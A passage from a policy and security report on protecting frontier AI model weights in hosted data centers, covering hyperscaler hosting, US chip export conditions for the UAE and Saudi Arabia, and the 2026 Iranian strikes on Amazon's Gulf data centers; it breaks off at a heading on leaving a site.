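A developer could easily end up with worse security by running its own data centers than by renting from a hyperscaler. A hyperscaler can spread the cost of a large security team over many customers. It also has years of practice in screening technicians, tracking equipment and responding to break-ins. Amazon, for example, has run isolated regions for US intelligence agencies since 2014. A developer new to this work would have to build such a team while racing to train its next model.

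Large technology companies also have experience limiting their own employees' access. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* recommends temporary access with a colleague's approval, much like the rule OpenAI described for its weight storage. Anthropic noted that major technology companies already used this system widely against insiders and the most advanced attackers, and thought that small AI developers could adopt it too. Hyperscalers' greater experience with it is therefore not a lasting advantage.

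Amazon and Google have a more durable advantage because they design their own hardware. They can add a security feature to their next server or chip without persuading NVIDIA to do it, then install that hardware in buildings they control. A new host such as Volta is more likely to be limited to what manufacturers sell.

These strengths help most against outsiders and individual employees. They help less against the host's own executives, who are at the center of Habryka's dispute with Anthropic, or against a government that can give the host orders. Experience also doesn't guarantee good judgment, since Microsoft was one of the world's most experienced hosts when it relied on digital escorts. Still, for most models, a hyperscaler that uses confidential computing is probably safer than a first data center that the developer runs alone.

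### How much of the building to reserve

A developer that stays with a host can still choose how much space to share. In a shared hall, its machines are in the same room as other customers' machines. In a dedicated hall, they are in a separate room, in a building with other tenants. The developer can also rent an entire building and have the host operate it. The table compares these arrangements against five requirements from the SL5 draft.

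| SL5 requirement | Shared hall | Dedicated hall | Dedicated building run by a host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walls, shielding and power that meet ICD 705 and TEMPEST | No: other customers' equipment would be inside the barrier | Possible if the host plans it before construction; shared power and cooling are a difficulty | Possible if the host plans it before construction |
| Two fully vetted people present, and escorts for everyone else | Impractical: the rule would apply to every customer's technicians | Possible inside the hall, but not in the shared parts of the building | Possible, though the host employs most of the people |
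| Weight enclave physically separate from other systems | Only if a separate rack is enough | Only if a separate room is enough | Yes, even under the strictest rule |
| Hardware limit on all outgoing data | Difficult: customers normally share network equipment | Possible with a separate network and one exit | Possible, and the easiest to inspect |
| AI chips that control their own memory and resist tampering | Not with current NVIDIA chips | Not with current NVIDIA chips | Not with current NVIDIA chips |

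The bottom row follows from publications on current chips by NVIDIA and by Thiergart and colleagues. The other 12 cells are judgments based on the draft's requirements, because Thiergart and colleagues don't compare hosting arrangements. The third row could change when the Task Force decides whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building.

An ordinary cloud also conflicts with the SL5 air gap, because hosts administer their data centers remotely through systems that serve many sites and customers. For an SL5 site, the host would have to cut those connections and run separate administrative tools inside, as Amazon does in its classified regions. This is feasible for a whole building but would make little sense for a few racks in a shared hall.

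A dedicated hall is the hardest case to judge. It gives the developer its own door, cameras and network exit without the expense of a whole building. But the host's other customers may still share the loading dock, cooling plant and roof, where an attacker could work close to the hall's walls. A dedicated hall could be a good choice for SL4 if the developer can inspect those areas and the host agrees to restrict access to them.

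A shared cloud can plausibly reach SL3 today. SL3 requires dedicated machines for weights, so the developer would have to reserve whole servers, even in a shared room. Confidential computing alone would not be enough, because SL3 covers industrial spies and disgruntled employees, and a technician with $1,000 worth of equipment could be one of them. The host would also have to add two-person access, cameras and records that the developer can check. Without these, SL2 is a more realistic estimate.

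A shared hall cannot reach SL4 with current chips. RAND's study calls for TEEs at SL4 and SL5 that protect against physical attack, and AMD and Intel have declined to offer that protection. A state-sponsored group that carries out more than 100 operations a year could also afford to bribe or recruit a technician. Chips that withstood tampering might bring SL4 within reach of a well-run shared cloud.

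These measures wouldn't be enough for SL5, because the walls, the staff and the air gap would still fall short. RAND's SL5 design for running models also depends on a purpose-built site. A host could operate one, but the developer would have to ask for it before construction and pay for space that nobody else could use.

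## Export conditions on AI data centers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia

A developer can ask for security measures in its contract with a host. In the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, the US government could also demand some, because anyone shipping advanced AI chips to either country needed a license from the US Commerce Department. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) attached export license conditions, such as keeping certain people away from the machines.

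The public conditions mostly address diversion, in which chips, or computing time on them, reach someone the US government wants to exclude, usually in China. Measures against diversion can also protect weights, since guards who prevent chip theft also keep out intruders who might steal a model. But an insider can copy a model from a chip that stays in its rack and serves an approved customer.

In July 2026, the US Commerce Department dropped the license requirement for the UAE government and ten companies. This probably also ended the conditions on chips that those companies had already installed.

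### Microsoft's license and its agreement with G42

G42 is the UAE's state-backed AI company. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al-Nahyan, is the country's national security adviser and a brother of its president. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, which gave Microsoft's president a seat on the board.

The two companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which despite its name is a contract between the companies themselves. They consulted both governments while drafting it. Microsoft (2025) says it binds them to meet or exceed US standards for cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection and customer checks. Microsoft's summary does not mention model weights, though the cybersecurity and physical security standards would help protect them.

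Microsoft also needed a license for the chips. Commerce approved one in September 2024, according to a source in Axios' *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal*. The license required Microsoft to keep out personnel from countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and anyone on BIS's list of restricted parties. The ban covered people physically in China and employees of any organization with headquarters there. The license also prohibited training models on the chips for people from embargoed countries.

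These conditions gave model weights some protection by keeping one obvious group of potential spies away from the machines. The reported terms did not address Emirati staff, contractors from other countries or the UAE government. The level of protection also depended on how the license defined access, a definition that also mattered for the Pentagon's digital escorts. Microsoft and Commerce declined to discuss the license with Axios.

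Frontier weights may have reached the Emirates under these licenses. By November 2025 Microsoft had chips there equivalent to 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100s and permission to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more. Microsoft said it was using the chips already there to provide access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. This most plainly means that copies of those models were running in the country, although applications there could instead have sent requests to machines elsewhere. Anthropic says it adds computing capacity in democratic countries, but a host with the right to sell a developer's models may put copies in places the developer would not have chosen.

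Microsoft operated these machines but did not control everything around them. *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, a CSIS report by researchers who visited in late 2024, says that G42 and its data center company Khazna were building three sites for Microsoft with a combined 160 MW. G42 owned 60 percent of Khazna. The other 40 percent belonged to e&, a state-owned telecommunications company that also works with the Chinese manufacturer Huawei. G42 had removed Huawei equipment from its own facilities under US pressure.

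The visitors toured one data center, where G42 and Microsoft told them that its security matched ordinary US commercial standards. They found no evidence to contradict this, but questioned whether those standards would be enough to protect against state attackers as AI improves. RAND's Security Level 4 (SL4) requires more, including storing model weights on isolated systems.

### Controls on weights that never took effect

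The United States came close to controlling the weights themselves. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* describes the AI diffusion rule, issued by the outgoing Biden administration in January 2025, as a worldwide framework for exports of both AI chips and model weights. Under such a control, the government can review a plan to send a model abroad even if the chips are already there. A license requirement can keep a copy of the weights out of a poorly protected data center, though it can't stop someone from stealing them.

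Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with the rule. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced plans to rescind it and told BIS officials not to enforce it, according to the law firm Covington (2026). The rule was still in the text of the export regulations in July 2026. *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, reports that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that month that the administration no longer intended to replace the rule.

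The weight controls therefore never protected any model. Older rules still required a license for every sale of advanced chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia, so the government's main influence over the security of weights there came from licensing those sales.

### Stargate UAE

The US and the UAE agreed on a framework for AI cooperation during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025. Its centerpiece is a planned campus of up to 5 GW on about 26 square kilometers near the city, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). The first phase, a 1 GW cluster, is called Stargate UAE. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* lists G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners and gives 2026 as the expected date for the first 200 MW.

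G42 (2025) says it is building the cluster for OpenAI, which would operate it with Oracle under the plan the partners announced in May 2025. Neither G42 nor OpenAI specified in its own announcement who would own or repair the chips. If OpenAI and Oracle administer the machines, G42's staff don't need passwords to them. But a company that controls the building may still control physical access, which attacks such as TEE.fail require.

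Under the framework's reported terms, the UAE could buy the equivalent of 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, with one fifth going to G42 and the rest to US companies operating at the campus. Just Security noted in 2025 that the governments had not said what security conditions would come with the chips, who could use the data centers remotely, or what the penalties for violations would be. It also considered whether a Gulf state might someday try to seize the chips. At this stage, licensing still protected the chips from diversion because no shipment could leave without approval, but the published framework did not address model weights.

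In its announcement, OpenAI did not name the models it will run at the site, but it said that the UAE would enable ChatGPT nationwide and that the cluster could serve people within 2,000 miles. To serve them from Abu Dhabi, OpenAI would have to keep working copies of its models there. OpenAI promises to review each model in its security policy for such projects. That review is the clearest public protection for those copies, but OpenAI can change the policy.

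Commercial ties could make it harder to refuse a particular model. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reports new agreements with Abu Dhabi's government, investment institutions and energy companies. Regional funds were also reportedly discussing joining a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round. Abu Dhabi would then be OpenAI's customer and possibly its investor, while a company under the UAE's national security adviser built the data center. Investing would, however, give Abu Dhabi a reason to protect OpenAI's weights, as it gave Microsoft.

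### The November 2025 approval

In October 2025, the US government approved chip exports to the UAE for American companies such as Oracle but not yet for G42, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025).

The following month, Commerce authorized up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell processors each for G42 and for Humain, the AI company of Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. That was enough to fill a data center of about 100 MW in each country. G42 had earlier sought 100,000 chips a year. Just Security quotes Commerce as making the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements," but the detailed conditions are not public. They may have included measures to protect model weights, such as access logs or limits on remote administration.

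The UAE's ambassador in Washington announced the first chip shipments in May 2026, and only a first batch of undisclosed size had reached G42 before the rules changed in July.

### G42's Regulated Technology Environment

G42 said that its Regulated Technology Environment (RTE), a security and compliance framework approved under Commerce's guidelines, would govern the new chips. In The National's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026), Talal Al Kaissi, who heads G42's cloud and AI infrastructure company, Core42, traces the RTE to the assurance agreement and says that the US government and Microsoft heavily influenced its design. One part of the RTE guards against physical diversion of chips, and another restricts access to the systems.

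Semafor gives more detail about G42's security. It doesn't use the name RTE but is probably describing the same framework. The judgments in the last two columns are inferences from how each measure works.

| Measure at G42's data centers | Effect on diversion | Effect on theft of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of customers, workers and visitors, with no Chinese nationals on staff | Keeps some excluded users away from the chips | Removes some possible spies, but not others whom a state could recruit |
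| Computing machines physically separate from cameras and cooling systems | Little | Closes a route through poorly protected building equipment |
| Encryption that meets the US standard FIPS 140-2 | Little | Protects stored or transmitted copies, but not weights in a running model |
| Constant monitoring of activity, including changes in computing load | Can reveal a customer who is training a very large model | Can reveal unusual access, if someone independent reads the records |
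| Hardware only from Western countries | Little | Reduces the risk of a Chinese backdoor |

G42 also showed the CSIS group documents that listed more than 100 controls it had voluntarily adopted from NIST's catalogue, along with extra checks on customers who train frontier models. CSIS considered many of these measures standard for commercial data centers. Without technical details, it could not judge how well they would work against attacks by a state.

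The RTE is meant to assure the US government that G42 can keep other people out. A developer also needs protection from G42 itself and from the government that backs it. Confidential computing would help protect against G42's administrators, but neither G42 nor Semafor mentions it. Monitoring by the host does not solve the problem, because the monitoring staff would work for a company that might later be ordered to help steal the weights.

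### Who can receive chips without a license

Effective July 10, 2026, BIS moved the UAE out of two groups of countries that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons or missiles, and into Country Group A:5, which includes close US allies. It made the change in a Federal Register rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*. Countries in A:5 are normally exempt from the license requirement for advanced AI chips, but BIS kept the requirement for the UAE and exempted only the recipients it had approved.

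| Recipient in the UAE | License for advanced AI chips | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Not needed | The exemption excludes state-owned companies and government contractors |
| G42 and Core42 | Not needed | Approval lapses on April 6, 2027 unless BIS acts |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Not needed | No expiry date |
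| MGX, an Abu Dhabi AI investment fund | Needed | BIS intends to review applications favorably |
| Everyone else, including Anthropic | Needed | A company can ask BIS to add it to the list |

The company that receives the chips and every end user must be on the list. Other export rules still apply to listed companies. Covington explains that a shipment needs a license if it is for a company headquartered in China, or if the exporter has reason to know that the chips will train models for Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. G42 needs permission to transfer its chips to an unlisted company, even within the UAE.

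These rules still protect the chips as physical goods but do less about customers who use them remotely. According to Just Security, the earlier limits on remote access from China were conditions of licenses that no longer apply.

In the rule, BIS relied on text left over from the abandoned diffusion rule to keep the license requirement for the most powerful chips, so part of the diffusion rule is now in use in the UAE. BIS did not mention model weights or revive the part of the diffusion rule that covered them.

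### The April 2027 deadline

The approval of G42 and Core42 lasts 270 days, until April 6, 2027. In its explanation, BIS said that the two companies must apply to keep their status if they have not become US companies by then. Under the regulation itself, however, the approval expires on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise, and the regulation includes no automatic extension for a company that has become American. Covington reads the two passages together and concludes that becoming a US company would be enough to keep the approval.

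The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide on an application, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS then has five days to notify the applicant. If the officials use all of that time, G42 would have to apply by March 2 to have an answer before the deadline.

BIS did not define "US company." G42 might only have to incorporate in an American state, or it might have to sell a majority stake. It could also put its most sensitive operations under a separate American board. Export control experts consulted for EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) had never seen such a clause and didn't know how seriously to take it. They suggested that Washington might want a way out if problems arise, a bargaining chip, or a stake in the company.

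Emirati officials had privately indicated that G42 would become an American company with mostly US ownership, according to people cited in Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. In September, Bloomberg reported exploratory talks about a majority sale. By early November, G42 said only that it had substantial ties to the United States and was still assessing its options. The political economist June Park, quoted in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026), expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the approval without restructuring the company.

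American ownership would give US authorities more power over G42's managers and records. It would also undercut G42's offer of "sovereign AI", which promises customers they can keep their data under their own legal control. But it would not change where weights in Abu Dhabi are stored, where much of the staff works, or which army is nearest.

### Whether earlier conditions still apply

A company that accepted export conditions in 2024 or 2025 is probably free of them now. Under BIS's export regulations, exporters and foreign recipients "are no longer bound by these conditions" once the same items can be exported without a license. Commerce added this provision in 1999 and described it in the notice as a clarification that existing conditions end in such cases.

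BIS has applied the provision to machines already in use. Its *SNAP-R FAQs* discuss a program that approves foreign companies in advance. If an item no longer needs a license, the program's conditions stop applying to both new shipments and the company's ongoing use of the item.

The table applies this reading to the Gulf. BIS did not address earlier licenses in the July rule, and the licenses are not public, so the first two answers are only probable.

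| Chips | Do US license conditions apply now? |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's chips in the UAE, shipped under the 2024 and 2025 licenses | Probably not since July 10, 2026 |
| G42's chips, shipped under the November 2025 approval | Probably not since July 10, 2026 |
| Chips that listed recipients receive without a license | No, and they never did |
| Chips that an unlisted company in the UAE received under a license | Yes |
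| Humain's chips in Saudi Arabia | Yes |

Companies remain liable for violations committed before the change. They also remain bound by their private contracts, such as Microsoft's agreement with G42, but the other company has to enforce those. The US government can't punish G42 for breaking a promise to Microsoft the way it can punish a breach of a license.

Nothing in the provision would revive old conditions if G42's approval lapses in April. Chips G42 receives before then would stay in its data centers without any conditions. BIS could require G42 to protect all its chips, old and new, in return for a renewal or later licenses. That would work only while G42 wanted more American chips.

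### What has happened since July

Al Kaissi rejected suggestions that G42 would relax its security after the rule change and said it would continue to implement the RTE. He may well mean it, since Commerce can consider G42's record when deciding on renewal. But G42 has a commercial reason to cut back. One of its executives had told the CSIS group that compliance made costs too high and was driving customers to competitors with weaker controls. If G42 dropped a measure, outsiders might not find out, because the reporting duties have probably ended along with the other conditions.

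An executive of a state-owned AI company said in October that work on Stargate UAE had never stopped, and El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial y centros de datos en el Golfo Pérsico?* describes the first 200 MW as almost finished. The National's coverage that month described the progress of this phase as less certain. It also cited a Reuters report that the UAE was turning the 5 GW plan into a network of smaller sites after Iranian strikes on data centers in the region. A developer using several of these sites would have to inspect more buildings and protect more copies of its model weights.

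### Saudi Arabia's Humain

Humain received the same allowance as G42 in November 2025, but BIS did not mention Saudi Arabia in the July rule, so Humain did not benefit from it. Humain holds a license, which BIS can revoke, rather than a standing approval. By December 2025 it had received at least some Blackwell chips, but far fewer than the 600,000 it publicly aims to acquire over three years.

American partners in Saudi Arabia also face different rules from those in the UAE. Saudi Arabia belongs to Country Group D:4, one of the groups for which BIS still enforces the license requirement for advanced chips. Microsoft or OpenAI can now send chips to its own data center in Abu Dhabi without a license, but either company would need one for a site in Riyadh, and BIS could attach conditions to that license.

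Park offered several possible reasons for the difference. The UAE has been a US Major Defense Partner since September 2024, a status that only India shares. BIS also keeps an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities against smuggling. Park did not know whether Humain had a comparable arrangement. Ties to China do not clearly distinguish the two countries, because Huawei has run a cloud service in Saudi Arabia since 2023 and Emirati state funds still invest in China.

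The stricter Saudi rules are better for weight security because US officials can still ask Humain for reports and threaten its license if it breaks a condition. G42's equivalent duties have probably lapsed. It is not public whether Humain's conditions protect weights or only chips. In both countries, developers have to rely mainly on their own contracts to protect weights.

### Arguments for and against the UAE rule

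The US government defends the rule partly as a reward. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the country's defense partnership, its support in the war with Iran, and its commitment to prevent diversion. The UAE has also promised to match its own AI construction with investment in American data centers. Core42, for example, is expanding a site in New York from 18 to 60 MW. Such investment could give developers more US capacity for models they don't want to send abroad, though it does not secure a data center in Abu Dhabi.

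Supporters also argue that the deals tie the UAE to American technology. The country signed a US-led declaration on economic security in January 2026, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. Microsoft officials told the CSIS group that chip exports could "lock" the UAE into an American system because switching would be expensive. CSIS was skeptical because Anthropic uses several clouds and G42 was already spreading its work across different makers' chips. The deals could also make American developers dependent on the UAE, since a developer with customers and machines in Abu Dhabi would find it costly to leave.

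The best argument that the export conditions protect model weights is that most of the operators would be American. Eight of the ten companies on the list are American, and under the terms reported in 2025, four fifths of the chips would go to US companies. An American operator can choose its administrators and refuse suspicious requests, and it answers to US courts. But its employees in Abu Dhabi have to obey local law, and it may depend on a local company for the building.

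Just Security argues that model weights in the Gulf may become harder to protect because the US government now has less visibility, legal authority and freedom to act there. It also found no new Emirati security commitments in return. BIS expects to receive about 50 fewer license applications a year, across all kinds of goods, and it could have asked questions or attached conditions with each one.

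They also doubt that the UAE has separated itself from China. G42 sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies, but Bloomberg reported that the stakes went to Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoon also oversees. The Emirati air force trained with China's in Xinjiang in July 2024. One senior Emirati strategist called a complete break with China "anathema". CSIS did not expect such a break and asked instead whether the UAE could keep China out of its most sensitive technology. American officials who favored the change saw the UAE's decision to fight alongside the United States as proof that it was reliable.

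The suspicion has also grown because Tahnoon and others agreed to buy 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, for $500 million just before Trump's second inauguration. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary to testify about the rule, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The White House denies any conflict of interest. The dispute matters to developers because a future Congress or president could reverse the policy after developers have built in the Gulf.

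Local jurisdiction is the more serious problem for weights, though most of RAND's analysis leaves it aside. The UAE's national security adviser chairs G42, the company building Stargate UAE. CSIS recounts reports that DarkMatter, an Emirati company involved in covert hacking and surveillance, dissolved after a scandal in 2019 and that G42 absorbed much of it. The Emirati government can also now buy, without a license, the chips it would need to run a stolen model. There is no public evidence that it has tried to take an American developer's weights.

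Because the UAE is aligned with Washington, it is less likely to pass a model to China or to seize one openly and risk a break with the United States. Alignment does less to prevent the UAE from secretly copying a model for its own use, since US officials might never discover the copy.

A developer can still demand by contract what the licenses used to require, including staff screening, independent audits and notice of any change in access. OpenAI and Microsoft are in a good position to ask, because G42 wants their business and support in Washington. The two companies could also add weight protections that the known licenses lacked, such as a right to remove their models at short notice.

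## Attacks on Gulf data centers in 2026

A host can keep its promises about guards, cameras and screened staff only while it controls the building. The United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. On March 1, an Iranian strike set fire to an Amazon data center in the UAE. The local fire department cut the power, and Amazon had to wait for permission to turn it back on. By September, Amazon had given up on recovering some customers' data.

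### The strikes on Amazon's sites

Amazon divides each cloud region into at least three availability zones, which are groups of data centers with their own power, cooling and networks. According to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), the zones in a region are all within 100 kilometers of each other. If one zone fails, the others are meant to take over.

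Two of Amazon's three zones in the UAE failed within about a day. Amazon first blamed a "localized power issue", as Alkira's *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026) recorded at the time. It then said that "objects" had struck a data center at about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time, causing sparks and a fire, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. About 36 hours after the first impact, Amazon confirmed that drones had directly hit two buildings in the UAE and damaged one in Bahrain by striking close to it. Its statement, reproduced in Securiti's *Major Service Disruption* (2026), described structural damage, power cuts and water damage from firefighting.

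The failures affected virtual servers, file storage, databases and the console that customers use to manage their systems. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* lists disruptions at three large Emirati banks, two payment companies and the ride-sharing service Careem. It also reports that the Uptime Institute, which studies data center reliability, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider.

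| Date in 2026 | UAE region | Bahrain region |
|---|---|---|
| March 1–2 | Direct hits on two buildings; two of three zones badly impaired | Nearby strike damages one building |
| Later in March | Amazon still repairing the second zone | Drone activity disrupts the region again |
| April | Full service not restored | A second zone fails and the whole region goes offline |
| July | Full service not restored | Missiles hit Amazon's sites |
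| September 15 | Data held only in one zone beyond recovery; work continues on the other two | Data held only in the region beyond recovery |

The July strikes came after a ceasefire collapsed, Just Security reported. Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of its armed forces, claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). Amazon's service there had already been offline for about three months, so the attack probably caused customers little further disruption.

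Most customers had moved their work elsewhere by then. Amazon says in Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* that it exhausted every option for recovering what was left in Bahrain. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reports that Amazon promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. By September 15 the disruption had lasted 198 days, and Amazon gave no date for restoring full service in either country.

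### Lost data and stolen data

Amazon reported a loss of service and data from the strikes, but neither Amazon nor the news coverage reported any theft of model weights. Theft would be a different kind of harm, because a developer can replace a lost copy of its weights with another but can't make a stolen copy secret again.

Amazon said that it was "unable to restore access" to the data, but it has not explained publicly what happened to the drives. Some may have survived, because a drive can remain intact in a building that no longer has power, cooling or a network. It is therefore unclear whether the data is still secret.

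It is also not public whether any frontier model was on the attacked facilities' servers. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* says that the US military uses Amazon's cloud to run an unclassified version of Claude, but it doesn't say whether that copy runs in the Gulf. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it attacked the Bahrain site because Amazon hosted US military work there. Amazon declined to comment.

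Microsoft's data centers in the UAE matter more for the security of model weights, because Microsoft has said it uses its chips there to provide OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. No strike on these data centers has been reported. But Centrum.cz's *Cloud není připraven na válku* (2026), a Czech news report, says that on March 31 Iran declared 18 American technology companies legitimate targets, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle.

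### How a damaged building exposes weights

A power cut soon erases weights held in the fast memory beside an AI chip. Copies on drives remain, so the storage zone is the main concern in an abandoned building. Cloud storage usually splits large files across many drives, so a thief might need several drives to assemble a whole model.

Firefighters enter a damaged building first, and nobody can screen them or find two vetted escorts for each one. Structural engineers, electricians and crews who remove wet equipment follow. RAND's example of attackers who posed as night janitors applies here, because a stranger carrying out a server looks like a repair worker.

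The usual security checks may also have stopped. In the UAE, the fire department shut off both the main power supply and the generators. Cameras, card readers and alarms without batteries would then have lost power, although Amazon has not published what happened to its own equipment. Guards may have to leave if they expect another drone, and ICD 705's five-minute alarm response is unrealistic during an air raid.

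A long closure gives an intruder the undisturbed time needed for hardware attacks such as TEE.fail. A machine without power has no readable weights in memory, but an intruder could plant a device in it and wait for the host to return it to service. Amazon says it is replacing the affected infrastructure in the UAE, which reduces that danger if it scraps the old machines. Amazon still needs to record where each discarded drive went.

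War can also cause a host to lose vetted staff. Just Security cites an estimate that about 15 percent of the UAE's AI workers were educated there, compared with nearly 70 percent in the United States. If many foreign technicians leave at once, the host must replace them quickly or give the remaining staff wider access.

Some measures that protect customers' data prolong the exposure of weights. On March 4, Amazon suspended the automatic deletion of backups and snapshots (saved copies of a disk). This made sense for a bank that might need its old records, but a developer that relied on automatic deletion to remove old weights would have kept copies it no longer wanted.

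Evacuating data creates another opening, because large outgoing transfers become normal. At the limit of 100 GB a day used earlier, a model of 2,800 GB takes 28 days to leave. If someone lifted the limit to speed up the evacuation, a connection of 10 gigabits per second could carry it in

2,800 GB × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10 gigabits per second = 2,240 seconds,

or about 37 minutes. There is no report that Amazon or a developer did this, but Amazon did change software and network routes in the emergency to restore service.

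### What has to exist beforehand

The most useful precaution is to encrypt the weights and keep the key on a server somewhere else, as in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design. After a strike, the developer stops releasing the key, and anyone who takes the drives can't read the weights. If the key server is in the same building, a thief may get the key too. The server should also be well outside the region, since Iran damaged sites in two countries within about a day. But machines can't reload the model if the connection to the key server fails, so a developer may want a second key server on another continent.

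Erasing model weights remotely is less dependable than destroying their encryption key. MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations*, a notice from a database company that used Amazon's cloud, told customers that their systems in Bahrain could not be modified or moved. A developer in that position probably could not have deleted a model either. Even with a working connection, overwriting 2,800 GB at an assumed 1 GB per second takes about 47 minutes. Destroying a key takes an instant and doesn't require contact with the damaged site, provided that no copy of the key is stored there.

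A developer also needs a rule about which models may be at the site. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor quoted by Tom's Hardware, said that the Pentagon's Impact Level 4 and 5 data stays in facilities in the United States, though the strikes might have affected contractors' data and non-operational data. The equivalent for a developer would be to keep its most dangerous model out of the region. The rule has to cover backups. It also has to name the sites that may take over if this one fails, or an emergency transfer could put the model in a less secure building.

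Contracts can settle the remaining questions, such as who accompanies repair crews and who witnesses the destruction of drives. They should also require the host to report any loss of physical control immediately, whatever the cause. A developer that read only Amazon's first notice on March 1 would have thought the problem was a power fault and might have left its keys available.

### The threat to Stargate UAE

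In April, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE, the cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI, as a potential target. It showed a map of the supposed site, captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". The site's location had not been publicly known, but two people confirmed to Reuters that it was near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and which Iran has targeted during the war. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reports this and gives the most detailed description of how the plans may change.

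Construction has continued. Just Security cited satellite images in July that showed progress, and G42 told Reuters in September that work was going as planned. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* cites a September Wall Street Journal report that nobody had signed a lease for OpenAI's expected 20 percent share of the 5 GW campus. If that was still true when the first phase was well advanced, OpenAI kept some bargaining power over terms but had little chance to change the building.

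The UAE has not officially confirmed any new protection for the campus. Reuters' sources, all anonymous, said that officials were considering:

- spreading most of the later capacity across several sites
- drone and missile interceptors and electronic jamming
- blast-resistant concrete, and backup power and cooling
- underground buildings, with the most sensitive data inside mountains

G42 said only that it continuously reviewed the project's details for security and resilience. In November, the UAE government's head of cyber security, Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, said data centers had to be secured "from the first design drawing". He wanted protection to extend to every vendor with remote access, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026). Microsoft's use of digital escorts shows why remote access matters, but Al Kuwaiti was stating aims at a trade conference.

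Most of these measures protect the service. Underground buildings could also help protect weights, because rock blocks radio signals and a tunnel has few entrances. Spreading capacity across several sites could make weights less secure. Suppose, with invented figures, that each site has an independent 10 percent chance per year of serious damage. With five sites, the chance of losing all of them is

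0.1^5 = 0.001 percent,

so the service would almost certainly survive. But if each site holds the same weights, the chance that at least one damaged building contains a copy is

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41 percent,

compared with 10 percent for a single campus. A large campus near an air base may be likelier to be hit than any of the smaller sites, which would narrow the gap. OpenAI could avoid most of the added risk by keeping its most sensitive model at only one of the five.

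### Whether the Gulf is different

Data centers elsewhere also burn, flood and lose power. AP points out that guards, fences and cameras are meant to stop intruders and can't stop missiles. That applies in Virginia as well as Bahrain. Mike Chapple, an IT professor quoted by AP, added that data centers are large and hard to hide. A developer whose site in Texas floods would face many of the same problems with repair crews and discarded drives. This is a good reason to take the precautions everywhere, but the risks aren't equal, since Amazon's Gulf sites came under attack repeatedly within five months.

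The United States also defends its Gulf allies. The UAE hosts American troops and has had favored export status since July. An alliance helps most against an enemy army entering a data center, which would endanger weights far more than a drone strike. Iran has attacked Amazon's sites only from the air. But the alliance also made the sites targets. Daniel Benaim, a former US official responsible for the Arabian Peninsula, told Reuters that the war was an "economic earthquake" for states that had marketed themselves as safe havens.

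Just Security's estimate suggests that the war could also remove the UAE's economic advantage. In addition to the six-month delay, it assumes that construction costs other than computer equipment rise by 10 percent and that war insurance costs 0.5 percent of capital spending each year. Under these assumptions, returns in the UAE probably fall below those in the United States. If the insurance covered the full $30 billion cost of Stargate UAE's first phase, the premium would be

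0.005 × $30 billion = $150 million a year.

None of the three assumptions includes the cost of protecting weights in an emergency.

An alliance with Washington also does little to stop local authorities from entering a damaged building and closing it to everyone else, which they have a legitimate reason to do. In Abu Dhabi, those authorities answer to the government whose national security adviser chairs G42. If a developer has doubts about that government, its encryption keys need to be outside the country before the building is damaged.

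## Leaving a site or contract once a model is dangerous

A developer may have reason to leave a data center that is working normally if tests show that a new model is too dangerous to keep under the site's current security. The developer can end the contract, keep paying but run the model elsewhere, or renegotiate who may enter the building and administer the machines. It can also erase the weights there, whether or not it leaves. A government can withdraw or tighten its approval of the site.

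### Ending the contract

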